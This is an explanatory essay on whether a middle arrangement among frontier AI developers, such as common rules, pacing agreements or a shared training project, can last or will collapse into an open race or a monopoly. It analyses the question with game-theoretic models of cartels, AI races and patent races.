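# Whether partly centralized AI development lasts, or collapses into monopoly or an open race

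## Arrangements between a single project and an open race

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state projects that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. There are few of them, because a single training run (the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers) needs huge quantities of specialised chips and costs more than most companies could raise. These developers can compete without restraint, accept common rules, pool part of their work or merge.

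In an open race, several developers advance as fast as they can, with no binding limits. In a monopoly, one firm, state or joint project controls the most capable AI, and no rival can catch up or constrain it. A middle arrangement is any lasting pattern between these two. Many plans for governing AI assume that such an arrangement is possible, but it could collapse into either extreme. Rivals who promise to go slower may cheat until their promises no longer limit them, or one may pull so far ahead that the others can no longer catch up or constrain it.

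### Six arrangements

In mid-2026, American AI companies were close to being unrestrained rivals. That July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

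A second possibility is a regulated oligopoly, in which a few large companies remain separate, each taking account of the others' moves, and all follow common rules. Belfield (2024) sets out one version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrowing from the inspections and treaties that govern nuclear material. A company planning a very large training run would first notify its government, then submit a case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval. The rules would be enforceable because a company that refused oversight could not get enough chips to train at the frontier. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a much looser arrangement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

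Rules of that kind set what a developer must do before it proceeds, but not how fast it may go afterwards. An agreement on speed would address this gap directly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, proposed one in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called it pacing, which means holding capability growth to a speed at which safety work can keep up. AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He expected some of this to be legally difficult without government support. Rivals who agree to limit output or price form a cartel, and an agreement to limit speed looks much the same to a competition lawyer. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wanted speed limits in legislation.

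Developers could also share the training and compete over the rest. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) describes this arrangement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. One central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. It would have to give several private companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt to particular uses and sell. Customers could still choose among these companies, but all of them would depend on the central project for their models.

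In a public-private partnership, states and companies own the training effort together. Belfield proposed a project led by the United States with its allies, with frontier training runs concentrated at a few heavily guarded sites. He argued that if costs kept rising, only the richest companies and states could afford such runs, and that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single technology giant or nation. The project would start as a pilot alongside existing developers and later absorb the remaining projects, so the arrangement would move closer to a single project over time.

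One end of the range is a single project with no competitors. Forethought's researchers thought this would probably be bad on balance, though they called the judgement very uncertain, and their main worry was concentrated power. A single project's charter could still include many checks, such as a duty to sell access through many companies. But they pointed out that such checks would depend on policy, whereas a firm with competitors has to offer good access to survive. Policy is easier to reverse than competitive pressure, so a carefully restrained single project could become unrestrained without any change in its structure.

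### Number, control and speed

People who argue for or against "centralization" often conflate how many developers there are, who controls them, and whether they limit their speed. Any one of these can change while the other two stay the same.

Even counting the developers is harder than it looks, because with shared pre-training one organisation trains a model that many sell. If the West had a single project, China's developers would remain, so the world would still have at least two. The Western project would be a monopoly in the strict sense only if the Chinese developers could neither catch up with it nor constrain it.

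The United States and China both have several AI developers, but they differ in who controls them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal described private companies as driving American AI development. Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Private firms also build the models in China, but Segal saw little question that the Communist Party is in command and sets the long-term strategy. Stronger government control does not require merging the developers, because governments can buy from several companies at once, as they do in defence.

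A single project would not necessarily be slow. A merged American effort with pooled chips could build a longer lead over China and use part of that lead to proceed cautiously. But Forethought's researchers also saw that China might merge its own developers in response and catch up. And if politicians had sold the merger as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to order a halt at the critical moment, however long the lead. Several separate firms could also go slowly, if something bound all of them to do so.

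| Arrangement | Who trains frontier models | Who controls them | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained rivals | Several developers | Firms, states or both | None |
| Rivals under common rules | Several developers | Firms, with outside checks | Indirect: tests and approvals take time |
| Agreement on speed | Several developers | Firms, perhaps with state backing | Direct |
| Shared training project | One project; several firms sell | Depends on its charter | Possible, not built in |
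| Public-private partnership | One joint project, at first beside others | States and firms together | Possible, not built in |
| One project | One developer | A firm, a state or a group of them | Only what it imposes on itself |

### Why rivals who want to slow down may not

Most of the pessimism about middle arrangements starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies it to AI companies: AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat.

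Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or race, meaning develop as fast as they can. Neither knows the other's choice. The payoffs below are arbitrary, with A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both holding back is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by racing. A signed promise does not help by itself, because defection (breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain on those who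 keep it) still gives a player 5 if the other holds back.

Real developers, however, choose repeatedly, and that can change the result. If A and B play the same game every year with no known final year, each can hold back as long as the other has, and race for ever once the other has raced. Each multiplies payoffs by a discount factor, δ, for every year of delay. This is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for a player who cares less about the future or doubts that the game will go on. Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Racing now brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good whenever δ is ½ or more. With δ at 0.8, for example, holding back is worth 15 and racing is worth 9. The agreement is then self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of its own interest, without a court to enforce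 it.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain, because racing every year is also an equilibrium. Restraint also depends on conditions that AI development may not meet. Each player must notice the other's defection soon enough to respond. If everyone knows which year is the last, nobody has a reason to hold back in that year, and therefore none in the year before, and so on back to the first. The most serious problem is that one round of racing might be decisive. AI systems that do a growing share of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement) could give a defector a lead that no later punishment would undo, which would in effect make the game a single round again.

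Another objection is that the numbers in the table may be wrong. The table gives the lone racer 5 however dangerous racing is. If racing risks a disaster that would ruin both companies, and this risk cuts the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2, then holding back together is an equilibrium even in a single round, since 3 is more than 2. Racing together is also an equilibrium, since 1 is still more than 0, and which of the two happens depends on what each company expects the other to do. If the danger is so great that racing against a racer has a lower payoff than stepping aside, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

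Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same three cases in a much fuller model. Two profit-seeking firms each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety work advances at a steady rate between those extremes. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of the safety work, both firms risk a shared disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which the disaster strikes given that it has not yet struck, stays the same or rises as the gap grows. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At middling levels both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. Much therefore depends on how dangerous the developers believe the technology is to themselves, which is a question of fact that cannot be settled with a payoff table.

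### Three meanings of "stable"

An arrangement may be stable in the sense that no party gains by leaving it, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't mean the parties like the arrangement. The open race in the first table is a Nash equilibrium, but both players would prefer a different outcome.

"Stable" may also mean that the arrangement survives shocks, such as a new entrant, a change of government or a breakthrough that makes leaving more attractive. In the repeated game, restraint requires a discount factor δ of at least ½, so with δ at 0.6 neither side wants to leave the agreement. If a breakthrough then raises the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 9, the required discount factor rises to ¾, and both sides want to leave.

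An arrangement can also be said to last if it survives for as long as it is needed, which depends on its purpose. Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for safety work. Belfield envisioned a standing regime in which governments know about every frontier training run on their territory and have assessed its risks, and he thought the institutions might take years or decades to build.

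An arrangement can last for its intended term even if it is not self-enforcing and could not survive a shock. For example, four companies might agree to hold back for eighteen months. Six months in, one of them would gain by leaving, so the deal is no longer self-enforcing. But the company stays, because a much larger training run would take months to prepare, some of its researchers would quit in protest, and its directors cannot agree on whether to leave. A rival's breakthrough would have wrecked the deal at any time, but none happens before the eighteen months run out.

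A fragile deal can be good enough if it is needed only for a short time. If, for illustration, an arrangement has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, it has a 70 per cent chance of lasting one year, a 49 per cent chance of lasting two, and less than a one in a thousand chance of lasting twenty. Such a deal is a reasonable gamble for Amodei's purpose but has almost no chance of serving Belfield's. However, nobody knows beforehand how long the safety work will take, so a deal that looked long enough when the parties signed it can turn out too short.

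### The position in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, a few American companies led AI development, most prominently Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Chinese developers followed some months behind with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of these about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, while noting that companies may have had stronger unreleased models. No agreement limited how fast these mostly private developers could move, but their voluntary commitments were the beginnings of common rules. Six American companies had signed the White House Accord, whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The signatories had until the end of the month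 to hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

There are three views on what happens to partly centralized AI development. One is that agreements to hold back break down into an open race, because each developer gains by going faster than it promised and the others find out too late. Another is that the field narrows to a single developer, because rising costs, self-reinforcing leads or a government takeover remove the rivals. The third is that a middle arrangement can last, because a few developers who can watch one another, expect to keep dealing with one another and fear the same disaster have enough reason to keep to it.

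## The case that agreements to hold back break down into a race

People who think any agreement to slow AI will fail can cite an old argument about cartels. Rival firms would earn the most in total if they acted together as a monopolist. But Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) points out that a member who can secretly break the agreement earns more than one who keeps it. Stigler thought it close to an axiom that "all agreements whose violation would be profitable to the violator must be enforced". Price-fixers can rarely ask a court to enforce their agreement, so they have to detect violations themselves.

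Stigler argued that a cartel that is slow to catch cheats has to ask less of its members. It sets prices barely above the competitive level, so members gain little by undercutting them. The equivalent in AI is a speed limit just below the pace developers would have chosen anyway. Such an agreement need never formally collapse, because it hardly restrains anyone. Stigler also warned that the published record exaggerates how often cartels fall apart, since the ones that hold together are less likely to come to light.

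### What it takes to keep a promise

Cartel members who cannot sue each other can still threaten to end the agreement for good after a single breach. This is the simplest such threat, and it kept the two developers cooperating in the repeated game above. Game theorists trace it to Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*.

To get the general condition, let K be what a firm earns in each period while everyone keeps the agreement. Let D be what it earns in the one period when it cheats and the others have not yet reacted, and let B be what it earns in each period after the breakdown. With a discount factor δ, keeping the agreement for ever is worth K/(1 − δ), and cheating now is worth D + δB/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping is at least as good when K ≥ (1 − δ)D + δB, which rearranges to

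δ ≥ (D − K) / (D − B)

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is how far the cheat's earnings then fall. With the earlier payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for keeping the agreement and 1 after a breakdown, the required discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or ½. A higher payoff for cheating raises it, and a lower payoff after a breakdown reduces it.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, calculated when collusion can last among n equal firms selling the same product at the same cost. If the cartel's total profit per period is 1, each firm earns 1/n per period by keeping the agreed price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns 1 for one period, but the price war that follows leaves every firm with no profit. Collusion can therefore last only if δ,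 the value today of one unit of profit next period, is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six. The threshold rises because each additional firm reduces every member's share of the profit and increases what a member can gain by undercutting.

Stigler had found a different reason why the number of rivals matters. A firm that secretly cuts its prices can take a few customers from each rival without alerting any of them, so its total gain grows roughly in proportion to how many rivals it has.

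These thresholds are not very demanding. If the discount factor reflected only interest rates, three firms would keep their agreement at any rate below 50 per cent per period, and six firms at any rate below 20 per cent. Large companies borrow at far lower rates. The pessimists therefore need another reason for firms to discount the future heavily, and in AI the obvious candidate is the possibility that one firm wins.

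### When the contest may end

Ivaldi and colleagues considered a market in which, with probability ρ in each period, one firm makes an innovation drastic enough to drive its rivals out. The cartel earns future profits only if no such innovation has occurred, so a firm weighs next period's profits by δ(1 − ρ) instead of δ. The discount factor needed to sustain the cartel rises from ½ to 1/(2(1 − ρ)) for two firms. The same reasoning for n firms gives (1 − 1/n)/(1 − ρ).

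| Chance per period that one firm wins outright | Two firms | Three firms | Six firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 10 per cent | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 25 per cent | 0.67 | 0.89 | Impossible |
| 50 per cent | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Once the chance reaches 1/n per period, the agreement fails no matter how patient the parties are. Ivaldi and colleagues concluded that competition authorities have less reason to worry about collusion in markets driven by innovation.

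In their model, each firm is equally likely to make the winning innovation whether or not it has cheated on price, so the hope of winning gives no reason to cheat. An agreement to limit speed is harder to sustain, because cheating would help a developer win. In the earlier example with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a year of secret racing might also bring a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 100. The expected gain from that year would then rise from 5 to 15, and the required discount factor would rise from 0.50 to about 0.85.

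A "period" here is the time a firm can cheat before the others respond, so much of the case depends on how long cheating goes unnoticed. If two firms could respond only once a year, a 50 per cent chance per year that someone wins outright would make an agreement between them impossible. The same chance is about 6 per cent per month, and if the firms could respond within a month, they would need a discount factor of only 0.53 to sustain an agreement.

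Research also seems harder to restrain than prices. Ivaldi and colleagues thought collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because rivals cannot easily see each other's work, and its results are uncertain and arrive long after the decision to invest. Irreversible investments are a further problem, because if a firm breaks an agreement by building a large plant, its rivals cannot undo that with a price war. Similarly, a developer caught racing can promise to slow down, but it keeps the more capable model it has trained.

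Cartels are also harder to sustain when firms have unequal costs, because a firm with lower costs has less to fear from a price war. If its cost advantage over a single rival is a quarter of its profit on each sale at the cartel price, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to accept an equal share of the market, compared with 0.50 if their costs were equal. Similarly, a developer that expects to win an open race has less to fear from the collapse of an agreement to hold back.

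Growth is the main feature of the AI market that helps agreements last. If profits grow at rate g per period, firms weigh the future by δ(1 + g) instead of the discount factor δ alone, so two firms whose profits double every period need a δ of only 0.25 to sustain an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues noted that growth often attracts newcomers, who undermine the agreement, but that it may help collusion where entry is difficult. Frontier AI is growing fast and is very expensive to enter.

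### The first models of an AI race

Cartel theory treats a breakdown as a loss to the firms and a gain to their customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) instead models a race that can end in disaster, and later formal work on AI races builds on its model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A number e, called enmity, measures how much each team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it is indifferent to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

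Suppose none of the n teams knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ and e both at 1, that is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

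In a model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, more information made the race more dangerous in many cases. With the same settings, the chance of disaster was 67 per cent when two teams could see each other's capabilities and 50 per cent when they could not. The stronger team cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind, and because each team chooses only once, neither can use the information to catch or punish the other for cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues said the model could be extended to include choices made over time or agreements.

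### Gan's model

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asked how much faster AI developers advance when they compete than they would under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout the period. Five per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

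Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger at every later level of capability. A slower developer therefore reaches each level better prepared, although it also spends longer there. A catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI at any one developer destroys the value of all of them. If there is no such catastrophe, every developer has a business of a certain value and one of them also wins a commercial prize. A head start improves the odds of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter, κ. At Gan's value of 0.075, a developer a year ahead of two equally placed rivals has a 55 per cent chance of the prize instead of one in three.

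Several inputs came from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. It assumed three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at that speed, and offered these figures "for the sake of example".

In the model, a developer slows down only if the value of one more month of delay exceeds a threshold. Gan measured that value as the cumulative hazard the month removes, where cumulative hazard is the monthly rate added up over the whole period. (A hazard of 1 per cent per month for a year adds up to 0.12, or about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe.) The threshold can be worked out from the choice facing one of three equal developers.

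Waiting a month costs it 0.25 per cent of what it stands to gain, simply because the money comes later. Waiting also lowers its chance of the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. Gan assumed that the prize is half of the industry's total value, so this costs the developer another 2.5 per cent. In return, the delay makes everyone safer, but the developer counts only its own third of that benefit. The month must therefore remove three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent, before waiting is worthwhile. With N developers, a monthly discount rate r, and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, the hurdle is

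Nr + κ(N − 1)π

It has three parts. Ordinary discounting, r, contributes 0.25 per cent. The hazard that falls on the other developers contributes (N − 1)r, or 0.50 per cent. The contest for the prize contributes κ(N − 1)π, which is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent.

Under a common rule, all three developers wait together, so nobody's chance of the prize changes and each gets the full reduction in hazard. The hurdle for waiting is then only the discount rate, 0.25 per cent per month. For a developer that waits alone, it is 33 times as high.

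| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three racing for a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
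| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research, and progress continues only because computing power keeps doubling every six months. It also maximises the developers' joint profit when harm to anyone else is not counted. If the rule is allowed to add at most a year, most of the benefit disappears.

The hurdle rises with the number of developers, from 5.0 per cent per month for two to 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. This assumes that each newcomer brings its own computing power and that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each newcomer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, developers do not necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

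A voluntary promise to follow the common rule would fail, because at that pace a further month of delay cuts the risk by only 0.25 per cent, and a developer acting alone would wait only for a cut of 8.3 per cent. Gan's payoff formula again gives a prisoner's dilemma. Each of the three developers gets about 1.6 times the value of its business without the prize if all keep the rule, compared with about 0.5 times if all race. A developer that returns to spending 50 per cent on research while the others keep the rule gets about 2.2 times, even after allowing for a greater chance of catastrophe.

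Restraint by one developer does only a little good. When Gan held one of the three developers to the near-halt that the common rule requires, the other two slowed, but only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule achieves when it binds everyone. The rivals slow down but don't stop, so the usual warning that they will press ahead is too strong for this case.

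Safety requirements have a similar weakness if they do not limit speed. When a quarter of all computing power went to safety, racing developers raised their research share to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to about 54 per cent. Under a common rule, the same safety share reduced it to about 4 per cent. Gan therefore expected the White House Accord, which requires audits but does not limit speed, to reduce some risk without slowing the race.

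In Gan's model, the race would stop without any speed limit if every developer published all its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, because each developer's research would advance all of them equally. Each would then take into account all the hazard its work added and slow to the pace of the common rule. The AI Futures Project used the same idea in a narrower proposal, in which companies would devote a minimum share of computing power to safety research and publish the results. A company that used this share for capability work would bear the full expense but share the benefit with its competitors. Gan's result holds only for complete and immediate publication. A delay restores part of the head start, private research restores the reason to race, and foreign rivals can read what domestic developers publish.

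### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan did not measure the strength of the contest. He assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. His result is therefore how strong the contest would have to be for profit-seeking companies to go that fast despite a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The contest may be that strong, or companies may be developing quickly because they think the danger is much lower.

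In Gan's case with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a month of delay is worth 1.7 per cent at the racing speed instead of 8.3, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12 per cent, developers would exceed the assumed speed even without a contest, because of discounting and because much of the hazard falls on others. Gan cited surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5 to 10 per cent. If company leaders think the same, it would be harder to keep them to an agreement, because each would see less reason to hold back. If they were right, the race they returned to would also be less dangerous.

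The results also depend on the other assumptions. Making the contest half as decisive cuts the research share under racing from 50 to 8 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 49 per cent, while making it twice as decisive raises the research share to its maximum of 95 per cent. Reducing the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's value has nearly the same effect as making the contest half as decisive. How much of the danger is attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after developers already count all the hazard they cause closes 39 per cent. Developers race faster than the common rule would allow in all of these variations, but the exact figures deserve little trust.

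### Rivals who can respond

The main objection to these models is that the developers in them cannot react to one another. Each of Gan's developers chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, and each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its safety level once. A developer that discovers a rival cheating cannot respond, so agreements fail for the same reason they fail in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Gan listed this among the model's limits, and accepted that developers who could see a rival's lead and respond might settle on a different speed.

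Gan's payoffs suggest that the difference could be large. A developer that cheats gets 2.2 because it finishes in 18 months while the others stay at a pace that takes 69. If the others went back to racing as soon as it did, it would get about 0.5, much less than the 1.6 from keeping the rule. An agreement between developers who noticed cheating quickly could therefore hold. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model observe and respond to each other, and they can keep to a safe pace when the danger is high enough.

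Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argued that the conditions for cooperation in a repeated game (patient players, no final round and visible moves) fail in AI development. The claim about patience is the weakest, because companies already plan ahead by building data centres for models they have not yet designed. The lack of visibility is a much more serious problem, because developers train models in private and may use them internally for months before release. His wider argument, that AI development has the structure of a tragedy, assumes that each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, which may not be true if the shared danger is large enough.

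AI development may have a last stretch in which there is no time to respond to cheating. In Gan's full-speed case, half of the gain in capability and three quarters of the hazard come in the last three of the 18 months. A developer that cheated near the end would need to stay hidden for only a few weeks, and punishment afterwards might come too late to matter. The other developers could foresee this and be tempted to cheat first. If anything holds them back, it is that nobody knows exactly when the last stretch begins and that racing is most dangerous then.

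## The case that the field narrows to one developer

An open race could end with one developer winning. Some of the reasons to expect this apply to any industry where a product is expensive to develop and cheap to supply. One applies only to AI, because a developer can use its best systems to build better ones. Much of the economic theory is about two firms racing for a patent. Frontier AI has several developers and no patent that shuts the others out, so that theory applies to AI only by analogy.

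### The cost of training

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and each extra user adds little cost. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, put the first stage of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, with many projections of a billion or more within a few years. The same model can edit text, write code and help to diagnose patients, so its developer can spread the cost over many markets.

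Suppose that training costs $10 billion a year and that serving each of 100 million customers costs $10. A single developer spends $110 per customer. Two developers that each train a model and split the customers equally spend $210. Economists call this a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower cost than two. A price war between the two firms would push the price towards the $10 cost of serving one more customer, which leaves nothing to pay for training. INET reported that, according to some observers, the leading developers in 2024 were barely covering their variable costs.

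The argument that the field narrows to one developer fails if the market is large enough. Forethought's note on a single Western project argues that economies of scale point to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If revenue is more than double the cost of training, a second project can take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly.

Their rule somewhat overstates how easily a second firm can enter, because it assumes that two rivals together earn as much as one firm would alone. Suppose a monopolist would earn $9 billion before paying for training, and each of two rivals would earn $4 billion. By the rule, a second firm can enter if training costs less than $4.5 billion, but it would lose money at any cost above $4 billion. If the two sold identical models and cut prices to the cost of serving a customer, the second firm could never recover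 its training costs. A market with high training costs therefore stays open to a second firm only if demand is large and customers see differences between the models.

The market has not yet tipped, meaning that no developer's advantage has kept growing until it won nearly all the customers. By October 2024, 14 companies had made models that surpassed the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and several developers were still competing at the frontier in December 2026. But each larger training run reopens the question of whether the market will tip, because demand has to keep up with the cost. INET reported that the computing power used for frontier models had grown 4.1-fold a year for 15 years.

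### Learning from users

A better model attracts more users, whose data help its developer improve it, which attracts still more users. People also get used to one system and find it troublesome to switch. INET listed both effects among the forces that could tip the market, though it judged network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people join, to be weaker for AI models than for social media.

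Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modeled a similar process. Two firms, whose costs fall as they gain experience from sales, compete on price for one buyer after another. If the firms care little enough, or much enough, about the future, the leader is more likely than its rival to win the next sale, and its chance rises as its lead grows. When firms care only about today's sale, this happens because they set prices by today's costs, and the leader's costs are lower.

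Between those extremes, the result is not guaranteed. Cabral and Riordan constructed examples in which firms learn everything after two sales and the leader gains neither advantage. For AI, much depends on how soon extra users stop teaching a developer anything new. If that happens early, followers soon catch up and the leader's advantage disappears. If it doesn't, the leader also has a reason to sell below cost, because each sale gives it experience that its rivals don't get.

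### The leader's reason to pay more

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist will outspend a challenger to stay a monopolist. Vickers's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), sets out their argument and the dispute it provoked.

Suppose a monopolist earns 9, and a challenger can enter the market only by winning a patent on a new technology. If it enters, each firm earns 4. These profits come from a textbook market where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and firms compete by choosing how much to produce. The challenger will pay up to 4 for the patent. The monopolist will pay up to 5, because losing the patent would cut its profit from 9 to 4, so it wins by bidding 4 and keeps 9 − 4 = 5. The monopolist will outbid the challenger whenever a monopolist's profit exceeds the sum of two rivals' profits, here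 9 against 8.

AI developers rarely use patents to shut out rivals, but they do compete for scarce chips, data and researchers. The same reasoning suggests that a dominant developer would outbid a newcomer for them.

This result can break down, though, if the challenger has more than one way to enter. If either of two patents would let the challenger enter, the monopolist has to buy both at 4 each, and the total of 8 is more than the 5 it would protect. The monopolist can block more routes if entry would start a price war. If competition would leave each firm with only 1, the challenger would bid at most 1 for each route, while the monopolist would lose 8 from entry, so it could profitably block up to seven routes. But it has to keep paying if new routes keep appearing. AI has many possible routes to a better model, so it would be hard for a leader to buy them all.

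The monopolist may also have less reason than the challenger to innovate. The economist Jennifer Reinganum showed this in a model where the outcome of research is uncertain and the innovation is so large that whoever makes it takes the whole market. Vickers gave a short proof of her result. The monopolist already earns a profit that success would replace, so it has a reason to let the old product run a little longer. The challenger has no such profit to lose, so it does more research and has a better than even chance of succeeding first. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the assumption about who moves first explained much of the difference between their result and Reinganum's, and Vickers broadly agreed.

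Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, also showed that if the winner can sell its patent, the monopolist loses its advantage and a challenger that is better at research always wins. But as Vickers explained, the two firms then earn the most by putting both technologies under one owner, so the market still becomes a monopoly whoever wins, unless competition authorities block the deal.

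The argument's most important limit for AI is that it explains how a monopoly survives, not how one begins. When several firms lead, each wants newcomers kept out but would prefer that the others pay for it. Vickers found that a joint venture could solve this problem, but that incumbents would want one only if the new technology was not a major improvement. Frontier AI has several leaders, and its developers expect major improvements.

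### Rivals who give up

A trailing developer may quit the race before a rival forces it out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a patent race that is profitable for one firm but loses money for both if both stay in. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. Both firms gain experience at the same rate, so the one that started first stays ahead.

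In this model the follower quits immediately, even if it started only slightly later and has almost as good a chance of winning. The leader will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even against a rival, and will then never leave. The follower would still expect a loss at that point and would have to drop out. Since it can foresee this, it drops out now and saves its money.

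The follower stays in the race if the market is profitable enough for two firms or if it has some way to get ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues described two such ways. If research has several stages, a lucky follower may finish an early stage first and become the favourite. A follower can also catch up in secret if firms see each other's progress only after a delay.

Suppose that, in the model with a delay, the prize is 10, and in each period a firm can take one step for a cost of 1 or sprint two steps for a cost of 3. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower two. If they finish together with equal progress, each has a half chance of the prize. The leader would prefer to take a single step, but if it always did so, the follower would sprint and tie. In equilibrium, each firm sprints 40 per cent of the time, the follower otherwise gives up, and the race ends in a tie 24 per cent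 of the time. A follower two or more steps behind always gives up.

As the detection delay gets shorter, a smaller lead is enough to make the follower quit. This complicates efforts to preserve a middle arrangement by making developers more visible to one another. Quick detection makes it easier to punish a developer that breaks an agreement, but it also helps a leader respond before a follower can catch up.

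How much each firm values the prize also matters. Christopher Harris and Vickers studied a race in which two players take turns moving and each can see where the other is. Suppose covering a distance in one move costs the square of that distance. Player A values the prize at 16 and is 4 units from the finish, while B values it at 9 and is 3.5 units away. B would have to spend 12.25 to finish in one move, more than the prize is worth to it. If B stops short, A can finish on its next turn without making a loss. B therefore never tries, even though it starts closer, and A proceeds at its own pace.

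A government that thinks its security depends on AI may therefore stay in a race that a profit-seeking company would leave. Harris and Vickers also found that wanting mainly to stop the other player from winning gives a player an advantage. They had monopolists in mind, but the finding could also apply to a state trying to deny a rival state the lead. Discouragement is thus more likely to reduce the number of companies within one country than to remove China or the United States from the race.

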